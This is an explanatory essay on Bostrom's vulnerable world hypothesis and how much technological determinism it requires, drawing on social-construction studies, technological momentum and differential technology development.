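# Technological determinism, social shaping and the vulnerable world hypothesis

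## What is the vulnerable world hypothesis?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that, if technology keeps advancing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing and global governance become far stronger than they are today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the claim and defined it precisely in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), but the worry is older. In 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society can go on existing or must destroy itself. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, lists his speech as an early version of the idea in its encyclopedia-style entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis*.

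Russell was talking about nuclear war, but Bostrom's claim covers technology in general, a term he uses broadly enough to include scientific ideas, institutional designs and even ideologies as well as machines. How seriously to take the claim depends partly on how much control people have over which technologies come into existence, a question historians, sociologists and economists have long debated.

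### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technology. White balls are beneficial, and gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Humanity has drawn many balls, most of them white, and no black one yet. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since he sees little sign that anyone was being careful. European ocean-going ships and weapons were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, but those peoples had not invented them.

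Bostrom's main illustration is an altered history he calls "easy nukes". In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom changes only this fact, imagining that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

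Szilard now has no good options. If he asks other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, few will listen, and if he tells them why, he spreads the secret. If he persuades the American government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, some of the banned physicists will work out the reason, employees will leak the secret, and scientists abroad will make the same discovery on their own. After a few cities have been destroyed, a government might manage to confiscate glass and batteries, but broken glass would still be lying everywhere. In the outcome Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, do without electricity, and live with informers, police raids and summary executions. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

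Nobody could have known which of these worlds they lived in before doing the physics. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) estimates that a kilotonne of explosive yield would cost on the order of $50,000 if somebody could convert electricity into it efficiently. Energy therefore isn't what makes bombs expensive, which makes the margin of safety look thinner than one might expect.

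In *How civilization could destroy itself*, a 2019 TED conversation with Bostrom, Chris Anderson raised the obvious objection that if nuclear explosions were that easy, the Earth would have blown itself up long before there were any people. Bostrom replied that some things are easy to do on purpose but never happen by accident, like stacking ten blocks. Nielsen explains that matter can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of chance events sample almost none of them, whereas a person who understands the material can go straight to the dangerous arrangement. He also describes a planet that would require no change to the laws of physics, with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each thinly coated in oxide. Fire would be unknown there, and the inhabitants would have no reason to suspect it was possible until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. At that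 point, any one of them could set the whole surface alight.

This seems to me^

[Correction: please delete the unfinished line just above, "This seems to me^". The section continues here.]

These replies answer Anderson's objection, but they defend only a possibility. We can't infer from the Szilard story or the magnesium planet how likely it is that a similar recipe remains to be discovered on Earth.

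### The definition

Bostrom formally defines the vulnerable world hypothesis as the claim that if "technological development continues", humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic ...".

Bostrom's hypothesis is conditional on technological development continuing. He does not include in the definition a claim that it must continue, so a world that stopped inventing would not refute him. He also refers to a set of capabilities, which allows for several inventions that look harmless separately but are deadly in combination. His metaphor of an urn with a single black ball makes this possibility easy to miss.

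Bostrom uses the term "semi-anarchic default condition" for the world roughly as it is now, which has three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make an act virtually impossible, even one, such as murder, that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has limited capacity for global governance, so it cannot reliably solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Many actors care a lot about money, power, status or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly themselves.

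"Devastation" means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's eight billion people is 1.2 billion. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. By comparison, the Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and the economy recovered most of that loss within a few years.

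This is deliberately far short of extinction. Bostrom wants to know when a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures. He thinks that even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a region.

### Four types of vulnerability

| Type | What makes the world vulnerable | Bostrom's example |
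| --- | --- | --- |
| Type-1 | A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization with it. | "Easy nukes" |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. | "Safe first strike": whichever nuclear power attacks first escapes retaliation |
| Type-2b | A great many actors have incentives to do slightly damaging things that add up to devastation. | "Worse global warming": the climate heats by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
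| Type-0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people who use it in good faith devastate civilization by accident. | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the Earth into strange matter |

The more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be to make for it to count as a Type-1 vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that such a world would count as vulnerable. It clearly would if the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release.

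Type-2a is closer to real events. Cold War arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads, and many strategists think missile submarines helped keep the peace, because neither side could hope to destroy the other's fleet in a first attack. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each government would have had reason to fear an imminent attack, and therefore to strike first, even if neither wanted a war. Bostrom notes that a race to build machine superintelligence could have the same structure, with the leading developer forced to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

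Two historical cases also come close to Type-0. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, Manhattan Project scientists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. It was lucky that the mistake was in the yield calculation rather than the one about igniting the atmosphere.

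### Why policing and governance?

The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed. Bostrom lists four things that could in principle stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance.

Bostrom quickly dismisses a general halt to technological development. He defines technology so broadly that a halt would require inventive activity to stop almost everywhere, which he considers unrealistic and, if achieved, a catastrophe in itself. He does favour slowing particular dangerous lines of work while speeding up protective ones, a policy known as differential technological development, but he thinks it cannot by itself deal with lasting vulnerabilities.

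Changing people's motives looks like a weak way to reduce Type-1 risk. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to devastate civilization, would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether it would take one such person, a hundred or thousands to cause that devastation with a future technology, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. He finds it plausible that the residual includes more than one person in a million, which would be at least 8,000 people worldwide. If it is 8,000, the range from one person to the whole residual spans 3.9 orders of magnitude. Halving the residual removes 0.3 of an order, so the risk falls by 0.3/3.9, or about 8 per cent. The remaining 4,000 people would still be enough for nearly every technology in the range.

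Narrower measures also have gaps. Secrecy fails when other people make the same discovery, controls on materials fail when the materials are as common as glass and batteries, and deterrence fails against people who don't mind being caught.

That leaves policing and governance, which appeal to Bostrom because a society could use them against a wide range of black balls without knowing in advance which one was coming. For Type-1 he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears an intentionally Orwellian "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software interprets the feed in real time, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. For Type-2a the governance gap is between states, so a state can't close it even by controlling its own citizens perfectly. Bostrom and van der Merwe, in *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), describe the remedy as a world order with a single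 decision-making entity, which could be a world government, a dominant power or a very robust system of cooperation between states. Some dangers would require both remedies. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single state that declined to monitor its citizens would put everyone else at risk.

Bostrom also argues that waiting for a clear warning may not work, because such systems take years to build, while a dangerous discovery could spread within days. He grants that the systems could entrench despots or leave the world with a single point of failure, and he does not say whether they would be worth having overall.

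Policing and governance do little against Type-0 vulnerabilities, where by definition even well-coordinated people would choose to go ahead. Bostrom arrives at these two measures largely by eliminating the alternatives, so his ranking depends heavily on his low opinion of restricting technology. If societies can reliably avoid making the most dangerous inventions, the case for requiring everyone to wear a surveillance camera is much weaker.

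### Who chooses the balls?

The basic urn metaphor sounds determinist. Bostrom writes, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent", and that if there is a black ball and research continues, "we will eventually reach it and pull it out". Each ball's colour is fixed before anyone draws it and comes as a complete surprise, so people can only decide whether to keep drawing.

Bostrom acknowledges that the urn metaphor is too simple and amends it. Perhaps the balls have textures that correlate with their colours, so that a researcher gets some clue about a ball before drawing it. Perhaps strings or elastic bands join some of them, so that one discovery brings others with it. The urn is presumably tubular, because some technologies must come out before others are within reach. And many people are reaching into it, rather than one careful person, all competing for money, fame and citations.

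Textures give people a basis for choosing which balls to draw, but strings make that choice harder, since a harmless ball may have a dangerous one tied to it. The crowd makes it unclear whether anyone can choose at all, because a rival may take the ball that a cautious researcher leaves alone. Nielsen's notes suggest a further amendment, which is that a ball's colour can change. Whether a given molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems it meets, so the danger of an invention does not depend on physics alone. If that is right, drawing one ball (a vaccine, say) can lighten the colour of another that is still in the urn.

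Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen proposes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make its own destruction near-inevitable, even with current policing and governance. He regards the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum. In the TED conversation, Bostrom said that the urn might well contain several black balls, and perhaps some golden ones that protect against them, and that he did not know in what order they would come out.

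Anderson was unhappy with the whole picture. He wanted to believe that the future is undetermined and that the kind of balls people draw depends on today's decisions. Bostrom answered that if people keep inventing, they will eventually draw all the balls. His answer assumes a fixed set of balls, and enough people and time to draw every one. It leaves open whether people can choose which balls they draw or only how soon they draw them.

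## What do technological determinism and social shaping claim?

Anderson and Bostrom's disagreement continues an old argument about technological determinism. The term covers two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that technical change follows a logic of its own, and people's wishes and institutions have little influence over it. The second is that technology shapes how people work, organise and govern themselves. MacKenzie (1984), in *Marx and the Machine*, calls the first "the autonomy of technical change" and the second the thesis that "machines make history".

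A person can hold either claim without the other. Someone might reject the first, thinking that cities could easily have chosen trams over cars, but accept the second, thinking that cars, once chosen, changed nearly everything about city life.

Only the autonomy thesis bears directly on whether people can avoid a dangerous invention. If nuclear weapons were inevitable, no research policy could have prevented them. But the fact that they transformed world politics doesn't show whether governments could have declined to build them. Much of the literature on determinism is about the second thesis, so it isn't relevant here.

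The usual slogan for determinism is Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. The remark isn't good history, since MacKenzie notes that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because they could collect dues more easily from peasants who had to bring their grain to a central watermill. He also points out that Marx's long discussion of factory machinery in *Capital* describes social relations shaping the machines. The word "determine" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a cause compels an outcome, or only that it sets limits within which people act, as when a lease determines what a tenant may do.

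### Heilbroner's fixed sequence

The economist Robert Heilbroner made the best-known case that technology develops in a set order in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He claimed that the technology of production follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", so a society cannot reach the steam-mill before it has used the hand-mill, or nuclear power before it has used electricity.

He knew of no empirical studies of the question, so he offered three suggestive pieces of evidence. First, different inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, as though they were working along one frontier. Second, technology seldom leaps ahead. Nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to get power from the atom in 1700. Third, he thought many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology could do in 25 or even 50 years, which would be odd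 if inventions appeared at random.

He thought two constraints explained this evidence. People in any age can use only the knowledge they have, and they can build only what their industries can make. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, but it was a toy. A useful steam engine required large iron cylinders cast accurately enough for a piston to fit, which James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to achieve even in the eighteenth century. It also required a machine-tool industry, specialised suppliers and a large stock of capital, which take a long time to build.

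These constraints are good reasons to think that some inventions can't come early, but much weaker reasons to think that any given invention must come at all. Even if nobody can build a nuclear reactor without first mastering electricity, a society could master electricity and never build a reactor.

Heilbroner saw part of this problem. He limited his claim to societies interested in developing productive technology, and he accepted that the rewards a society offers partly determine whether technology advances in war, farming, industry or the arts. His example is the system of interchangeable parts. It appeared in France and then independently in England, but failed to take root in either country because there was too little government interest and market demand. It succeeded in the United States, which had government support, high wages and no guild traditions.

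Heilbroner was also careful about the second thesis, which concerns the effect of machines on social relations. Factories did require workers who kept fixed hours and managers to supervise them. But he quoted the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan's complaint about engineers who said that the typewriter had brought women into offices. Japan had women office workers too, and hardly any typewriters. Heilbroner therefore settled for a "soft determinism", a phrase he took from William James. He thought technology seems autonomous mainly in a particular historical period, when markets have set technical change loose and the institutions for guiding it are still rudimentary. He ended his paper, the standard text of technological determinism, by suggesting that more public control of technology would make determinism less true.

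### Degrees of determinism

The political scientist Bruce Bimber sorted determinist claims into three kinds in an essay for the collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994). The strictest kind, "nomological", holds that the laws of nature and the state of technology so far allow only one future course of social change. The "normative" kind holds that technology develops on its own because a society has let efficiency and profit displace every other value in technical decisions. The third kind, about unintended consequences, holds that people cannot control technology because they cannot foresee what it will do.

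Bimber argued that only the nomological kind should be called determinism. Swer (2014), in *Determining technology*, objects that hardly anyone has ever held this view, which makes Bimber's definition precise but unusable. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, also doubts that nomological determinists exist outside the popular media. He classes Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner, whom critics often accuse of strict determinism, as normative determinists.

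If nomological determinism were true, no policy could keep a black ball technology from arriving. Under normative determinism, a society could regain control if it stopped treating efficiency as decisive. Unintended consequences would be a problem even for a society with complete control over its research, as in Bostrom's Type-0 cases, where people devastate civilization by accident.

Normative determinism can also be self-fulfilling. Dotson gives the example of American farming in the mid-twentieth century, when talk of "agribusiness" made large industrial farms look like the inevitable next stage. Officials who believed this adopted policies that favoured such farms, and the farms' success then seemed to confirm the prediction. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael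 Thad Allen, who make the more general point that technology may not drive history, but it matters that influential people think it does.

Few scholars call themselves determinists. Chandler (1995), in *Technological or Media Determinism*, warned students that sociologists often use the word as a term of abuse. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), likewise observes that the people who use the term are mostly critics dismissing claims they reject. But the term's bad reputation is a poor guide to whether a particular determinist claim is true.

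Dafoe wanted to rescue the term "technological determinism", which he uses for claims that put more weight on technology's autonomy and its power to shape society. He arranges positions along a continuum from hard determinism, in which technology develops by itself and determines what society will be like, to radical constructivism, in which social groups decide everything about a technology, including whether it counts as working. Paragas and Lin, in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, also treat technological and social determinism as a continuum. Constructivists hold different positions along it. Brey (1997), in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, distinguishes strong constructivism from a mild version, which leaves room for technical factors, and from actor-network theory, which treats neither people nor things as the prior cause.

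### The social construction of the bicycle

The most influential alternative to determinism came from the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. Their paper *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984) applied a rule from the sociology of science to machines. Under this rule, sociologists should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. For example, they shouldn't explain physicists' belief in X-rays by the fact that X-rays exist, and look for social causes only when explaining belief in N-rays, which don't exist. Under the equivalent rule for technology, sociologists shouldn't explain a machine's success by saying that it worked better. Whether a machine "works" is something people come to agree on, so sociologists have to explain that agreement too.

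Pinch and Bijker's main technological example is the bicycle. In the 1870s the standard machine was the high-wheeled Ordinary, or penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a larger wheel carried the rider further with each turn, and makers built wheels as large as riders' legs allowed. The rider sat high, almost above the axle, and could easily pitch over the handlebars. By 1898 "bicycle" meant a low machine with two wheels of similar size, a chain to the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air-filled tyres. Pinch and Bijker wanted to show that this design wasn't obviously better to people at the time, even though it seems so in hindsight.

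They begin by identifying the *relevant social groups*, each made up of people who share a view of what the artefact is. For the Ordinary, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and anti-cyclists. They then describe the artefact's *interpretive flexibility*, the different meanings it has for these groups. Young men liked the Ordinary because it was fast and dangerous enough to take courage to ride. Women, who were expected to ride in long skirts, and older men considered it unsafe. These groups therefore saw different problems, and inventors tried to solve them in different ways, with smaller front wheels, saddles set further back, and tricycles.

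The third step is *closure*, when the argument dies down and one design comes to seem like the natural one. Pinch and Bijker describe two ways this can happen. In the first, manufacturers announce that the problem no longer exists, for example by advertising a bicycle as safe, which may be enough if people believe them. In the second, a design wins by solving a problem it was not meant for. The air tyre is an example, and the course notes *The Social Construction* summarise its story. John Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration, but engineers thought it impractical, many people found it ugly, and sporting cyclists didn't mind vibration. Then the tyre turned out to make bicycles faster, which won over the racers and settled the argument.

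In the final stage of the method, as described in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (Rosen, 1993), researchers link these mechanisms of closure to the wider culture. Here they would ask why young men's taste for speed had so much influence.

The case is good evidence against the idea that technical efficiency alone determines which design succeeds. Engineers could measure a bicycle's speed, but not how much speed ought to matter compared with safety or comfort. Recumbent bicycles, on which the rider leans back, are a later example. They hold many of the speed records for human-powered vehicles, yet the sport's governing body barred them from ordinary racing in 1934, and most cyclists have never ridden one.

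### Momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes proposed a middle position that he called technological momentum. He studied large systems such as electricity networks, which include companies, engineers, laws and customers as well as machines. When a system is young, people can shape it fairly easily. As it grows, it acquires expensive infrastructure, along with trained specialists, suppliers and investors who have reasons to keep it going in the same direction. Hughes thought constructivists were mostly right about young systems and determinists were closer to the truth about mature ones.

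One of his cases was the German chemical industry. The firm BASF learned to run reactions with hydrogen at high pressure to make ammonia, which Germany used for explosives in the First World War. After the war, BASF looked for other uses for its factories and specialists. It made methanol, and then worked on turning coal into petrol. By 1933 its successor, IG Farben, had put so much money into synthetic petrol, which could not compete on price, that it made an agreement with the Nazi government to guarantee a market for it. Although no law of nature required anyone to make petrol from coal, the firm's earlier choices had made stopping very costly.

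Momentum is a theory of how hard it is to redirect an existing system. It gives a reason to act early, but we can't infer from it whether someone else would have started the same system if its first builders had held back.

### Winner's objection

In a 1991 address to the Society for Philosophy and Technology, the political theorist Langdon Winner complained that constructivists explained in great detail how artefacts come about and then lost interest in what the artefacts did to people. The bicycle is a fair example of what this leaves out. Jungnickel's *Bikes and Bloomers* reprints an 1893 piece from *Bicycling News* in which Ada Earland marvels at how quickly public opinion on women's dress was changing and looks forward to the end of the "dangerous and incongruous riding skirt". Skirts had influenced the design of bicycles, but a study that stops once the design has settled will miss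 how bicycles then changed what women wore.

Winner's other main complaint was that historians who count only groups with a recognisable view of an artefact as relevant can easily overlook people who had no say, and options that powerful groups kept off the agenda. He also thought that the constructivists' refusal to judge technologies left them with no basis for opposing one.

Aibar (1996), in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, replies for the constructivists. He says their relativism is a methodological rule that stops them from using "efficiency" as an explanation, and does not commit them to thinking all technologies equally acceptable. They know that groups differ in power and that closure on a design is rarely a democratic agreement. In his view, studying how society shapes technology should complement studying technology's effects. He also argues that if people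 without technical training have shaped artefacts in the past, weaker groups could do so too, at any stage, because a settled design can always be reopened "provided that enough work is done".

Aibar is convincing about relativism, and his last point is compatible with Hughes, who would say that the amount of work keeps growing. He is less convincing about the missing groups. He says that constructivist concepts can reveal which decisions never reach the agenda, but a historian using them still has to notice that something is missing, and the basic method starts from people who left a record of what they thought. Years later, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, Klein and Kleinman (2002) were still trying to fill this gap with ideas about social structure from organisational sociology and political economy. The gap is a particular problem for dangerous technologies, because the people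 an invention may eventually kill often have no opinion about it while others are designing it.

Aibar admits that his colleagues had paid too little attention to politics. Some of them wanted to change that. In *Do not despair*, Bijker (1990) suggested that colleagues who made only general statements be elected court jester, while others took part in making decisions.

### The design and the capability

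Dafoe argues that determinists and constructivists can both be right because they usually study different scales. The history of a few workshops over a few years is full of choices and accidents, but over centuries and whole societies individual choices tend to be harder to make out and a direction appears. Dafoe attributes this direction to military and economic competition.

We can check this against the bicycle. Much of its design was open, including the size of the wheels, the position of the rider, the tyres, and whose safety counted. But by the 1880s people could already travel several times faster than walking pace under their own power, on Ordinaries, tricycles and early safety bicycles. They would still have had that capability, in a less comfortable form, if Dunlop's tyre had failed or racers had refused to give up their high wheels. Most of the groups in Pinch and Bijker's study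 disagreed about which machine to ride. Only the anti-cyclists might have preferred that nobody rode at all, and the study doesn't cover what it would have taken for them to win.

The same is true of most of the classic case studies. Bijker and Law (1992), a standard collection, has chapters on fluorescent lighting and on how people came to agree on what counted as "steel". Both are about the form a technology took. Another chapter is about the TSR-2, a British strike aircraft that the government cancelled in 1965. The cancellation ended that design, but Britain kept the capability because it went on flying other strike aircraft.

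Constructivists have shown that people choose among designs, but this gives only limited support to the hope that people can choose among capabilities. How much support it gives depends on how many routes lead to the capability. Gilfillan, in a passage that Heilbroner quotes, counted 21 basically different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explosive. A society that rejects one of four routes still has three left, so its choice of design determines whether the capability arrives only when there is a single route.

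Determinists have their own problem at the larger scale, because almost any technology looks inevitable if it is described vaguely enough. In 1800, "some faster way of getting about" was a much safer prediction than "a two-wheeled vehicle driven by pedals", which was safer than "the diamond-framed bicycle". A determinist who retreats to the vaguest description is unlikely to be wrong but claims little. To show that a dangerous technology is inevitable, the description has to include the features that make it dangerous. For Bostrom's easy nukes, these are how cheap the bomb is, how few people can make it and how large the explosion is. These features depend partly on physics and partly on design, and the case studies are more useful on design.

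## How much determinism does the vulnerable world argument need?

Bostrom doesn't set out his case as a list of premises, but we can reconstruct it from four:

1. At least one possible technology, or combination of technologies, would by default devastate a civilization with policing and governance as limited as today's.
2. Technological development continues.
3. If development continues, people will at some point acquire that technology.
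4. When they acquire it, they will not already have adequate protection against it.

Together these claims imply that devastation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world has left the semi-anarchic default condition by then. To recommend policing and governance in particular, Bostrom must also claim that restricting research and changing people's motives would not be enough.

The determinism is in premise 3, the arrival premise, which can be read in two ways. On the weaker reading, it is only a forecast that people will end up with a black ball, perhaps because hardly anyone tries to avoid it. We can similarly predict that a man who drives home drunk every night will crash one day without thinking that he is unable to take the bus. The vulnerable world hypothesis requires only the weaker reading. Bostrom's preference for policing makes sense only on the stronger one, that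 people would probably acquire the technology even if they seriously tried not to.

### Four kinds of inevitability

"Inevitable" can also mean several things, and most of them are stronger than Bostrom needs.

| What is inevitable | Applied to a cheap nuclear bomb | Does the argument depend on it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival | Somebody will one day learn how to make it. | Yes |
| Timing | Somebody will learn how in a particular decade, whatever anyone does. | No |
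| Order | People will learn how before they have a defence. | Only for threats that a defence could stop |
| Form | The bomb will consist of glass, metal and a battery. | Only where the design decides how cheap or destructive it is |

Bostrom's definition includes the words "at some point", so he can accept that wars, funding and luck can shift the date of an invention by a century. He can also accept nearly everything Pinch and Bijker found about bicycles, since their evidence is about the form a technology takes. Heilbroner's claim that technology follows a single "grand avenue of advance" is much stronger than Bostrom needs.

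The argument does not even require the arrival of each dangerous technology to be inevitable. Suppose the urn contains ten black balls, and people have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each one forever, independently of the others. Their chance of avoiding all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. Someone who thinks there are many black balls can therefore expect people to find at least one without thinking that any particular one is inevitable. Anyone who thinks there is exactly one has to show that people would find it.

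### The completion conjecture

Bostrom had defended a general version of the arrival premise ten years earlier in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), where he proposed the "Technological Completion Conjecture". The conjecture states that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities" that any possible technology could provide.

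He reasons that research priorities affect when people get a capability but not, in the long run, whether they get it. If everyone neglects the direct route, they may still reach the capability indirectly, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that "even a tiny effort" is enough. Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator is a harmless example. *Differential Technology Development* notes that Babbage planned the machine in the 1820s and that people had built most of it by 1991, when nobody needed a mechanical calculator.

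Bostrom gives two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop, however long people tried. Or people might never develop a technology that they could develop and that is the only route to some capability, even though research continues elsewhere. Anyone hoping to avoid a black ball is hoping for the second, which the conjecture rules out by assumption. He also offers a weaker version, in which people obtain most of these capabilities. Under that version, they might well never obtain the dangerous one.

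The conjecture is compatible with much contingency. Bostrom allows that a rerun of history might have had no Industrial Revolution, only a slow trickle of inventions. He also points out that having a capability doesn't mean using it. Sandberg observes that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so some fairly simple machines will never be built. He finds this objection uninteresting because the conjecture is about significant capabilities, not individual machines.

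That answer is fair for most machines but less convincing for dangerous ones. Destroying a city is a basic capability that several governments already have, but doing it with household materials is much more specific and may depend on one recipe. In that case, there is no indirect route to it.

### Choosing the order

Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology, but he would discourage some lines of research, such as laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium. Any method that takes less energy or a smaller plant makes it easier to produce material for bombs in secret, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for this. He thinks enriching uranium would ideally become harder. He also advises against working on bioweapons and suggests thinking twice before speeding up DNA synthesis machines.

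Bostrom answers the objection that somebody else will do a scientist's work anyway. He argues that the scientist must have some effect on when the discovery happens, since otherwise there would be no reason to do the work. Even a month's delay could matter if a dangerous technology poses a substantial risk each month until defences are ready.

This is why Bostrom says that differential technological development, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding protective ones, is compatible with "plausible forms of technological determinism". Even if people will eventually develop everything they can, they may still be able to choose the order. Sandberg gives the example of vaccines. There is no strong reason why vaccines had to come after ocean travel, and if they had come first, they could have prevented the massive pandemics that followed Europeans to the Americas.

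Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a paper Bostrom wrote in 2002. The most developed account is by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, whose authors include Sandberg and Dafoe. They propose that governments and funders look at technologies as a portfolio, and use the timing of some to reduce the risks of others. Three kinds of technology can help:

- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. From the 1960s, American nuclear weapons had electronic locks to prevent unauthorised use.
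- Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing the source. A vaccine that works against a whole family of viruses would protect people from a new member of the family.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

The nuclear locks also show, on a small scale, why the order matters. Engineers find it much harder to add security to a finished system than to build it in. Sandberg reports that the military resented the locks and was slow to install them, and that the codes may have been set to all zeros.

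Encryption is a more encouraging case. A large enough quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use. Because mathematicians already know this, governments and companies are trying to replace that encryption before anyone builds such a computer.

The approach requires people to anticipate a technology's effects and to change its timing. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the peer-reviewed version of Sandbrink and colleagues' paper, concludes only that both are "sometimes viable".

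### A race between a threat and its protection

Suppose that a threat has a constant chance *a* of arriving in any year, that a technology which fully protects against it has a constant chance *b*, and that neither affects the other. Before either has arrived, the odds that the protection will come first are *b* to *a*, so the probability is *b*/(*a* + *b*).

If both rates are 2 per cent a year, protection comes first with probability 2/(2 + 2), or 50 per cent. If a policy cuts the threat's rate to 1 per cent and raises the protection's to 4 per cent, the probability is 4/(1 + 4), or 80 per cent. Both technologies are still certain to arrive eventually, so determinism about arrival holds, but the policy has cut the chance of facing the threat unprotected from 50 per cent to 20 per cent.

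The policy also shortens the dangerous period from an average of 25 years to 5. Without it, protection has a 2 per cent chance of arriving each year and takes 50 years on average, so a one-half chance of having to wait for it gives an average of 25 unprotected years. With the policy, the yearly chance is 4 per cent and protection takes 25 years on average, so a one-fifth chance of having to wait gives an average of 5.

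For the same reason, speeding up protection is somewhat better than slowing the threat by the same factor. Starting from 2 per cent each, halving the threat's rate and doubling the protection's rate both raise the chance that protection comes first to two-thirds. But the average unprotected period is about 17 years with the slower threat and about 8 with the faster protection, because faster protection also shortens the wait when the threat comes first.

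The assumption that the two don't affect each other is often false. Researchers may have to study a dangerous virus to make a vaccine against it, so a ban on the research slows both. Governments may also pay far more for protection once a threat has appeared, which would raise *b* sharply. The formula shows that order can matter a great deal even if arrival is certain, but a funder can't get the rates from it.

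### Threats without protection

If no adequate protection is possible, *b* is zero, and so is the chance that protection comes first. Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons may be like this. In such cases, differential development can only delay the threat. Cutting the threat's rate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent a year raises the chance of avoiding it for the next 30 years from about 55 per cent to 74 per cent. Even at the lower rate, the chance of avoiding it for 300 years is about 5 per cent.

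Thirty years may still be worth having, because many people alive now would live out their lives in safety and governments would have more time to build the institutions that Bostrom wants. But if the yearly chance stays constant, relying on delay alone will eventually fail.

The argument needs determinism most to support that proviso. Suppose the threat's rate starts at 2 per cent a year but halves every 20 years, perhaps because a taboo strengthens or the people with the relevant skills retire. The chance that the threat ever arrives is then only about 44 per cent, even over an unlimited future. Research could go on forever without anyone making this particular discovery.

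So the arrival premise amounts to a claim that the yearly chance does not shrink fast enough. Bostrom expects this because he thinks better instruments and wider knowledge make every neglected route easier, which is also the reasoning behind the completion conjecture. If he is right, the yearly chance will tend to rise, and a taboo will have to grow stronger just to keep it level.

### Cremer and Kemp's objection

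In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that much research on existential risk takes technological progress as given. Both worked in the field, Cremer at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom. They say the field's best-known texts treat dangers as the product of "inevitable and near-autonomous technological progress" and seldom discuss who is producing them or why. As a result, they argue, researchers concentrate on which technology arrives first and pay too little attention to the political and economic causes of risk, or to making people less exposed to it.

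Cremer and Kemp direct some of this criticism at differential development. Its advocates have to judge, years or decades ahead, which future technologies will be dangerous, then speed up some and slow down others all over the world, even though many of them are linked. Cremer and Kemp see no good explanation of why this should be easier than banning the dangerous ones. They cite the 1976 convention against military weather modification as a ban that seems to have worked.

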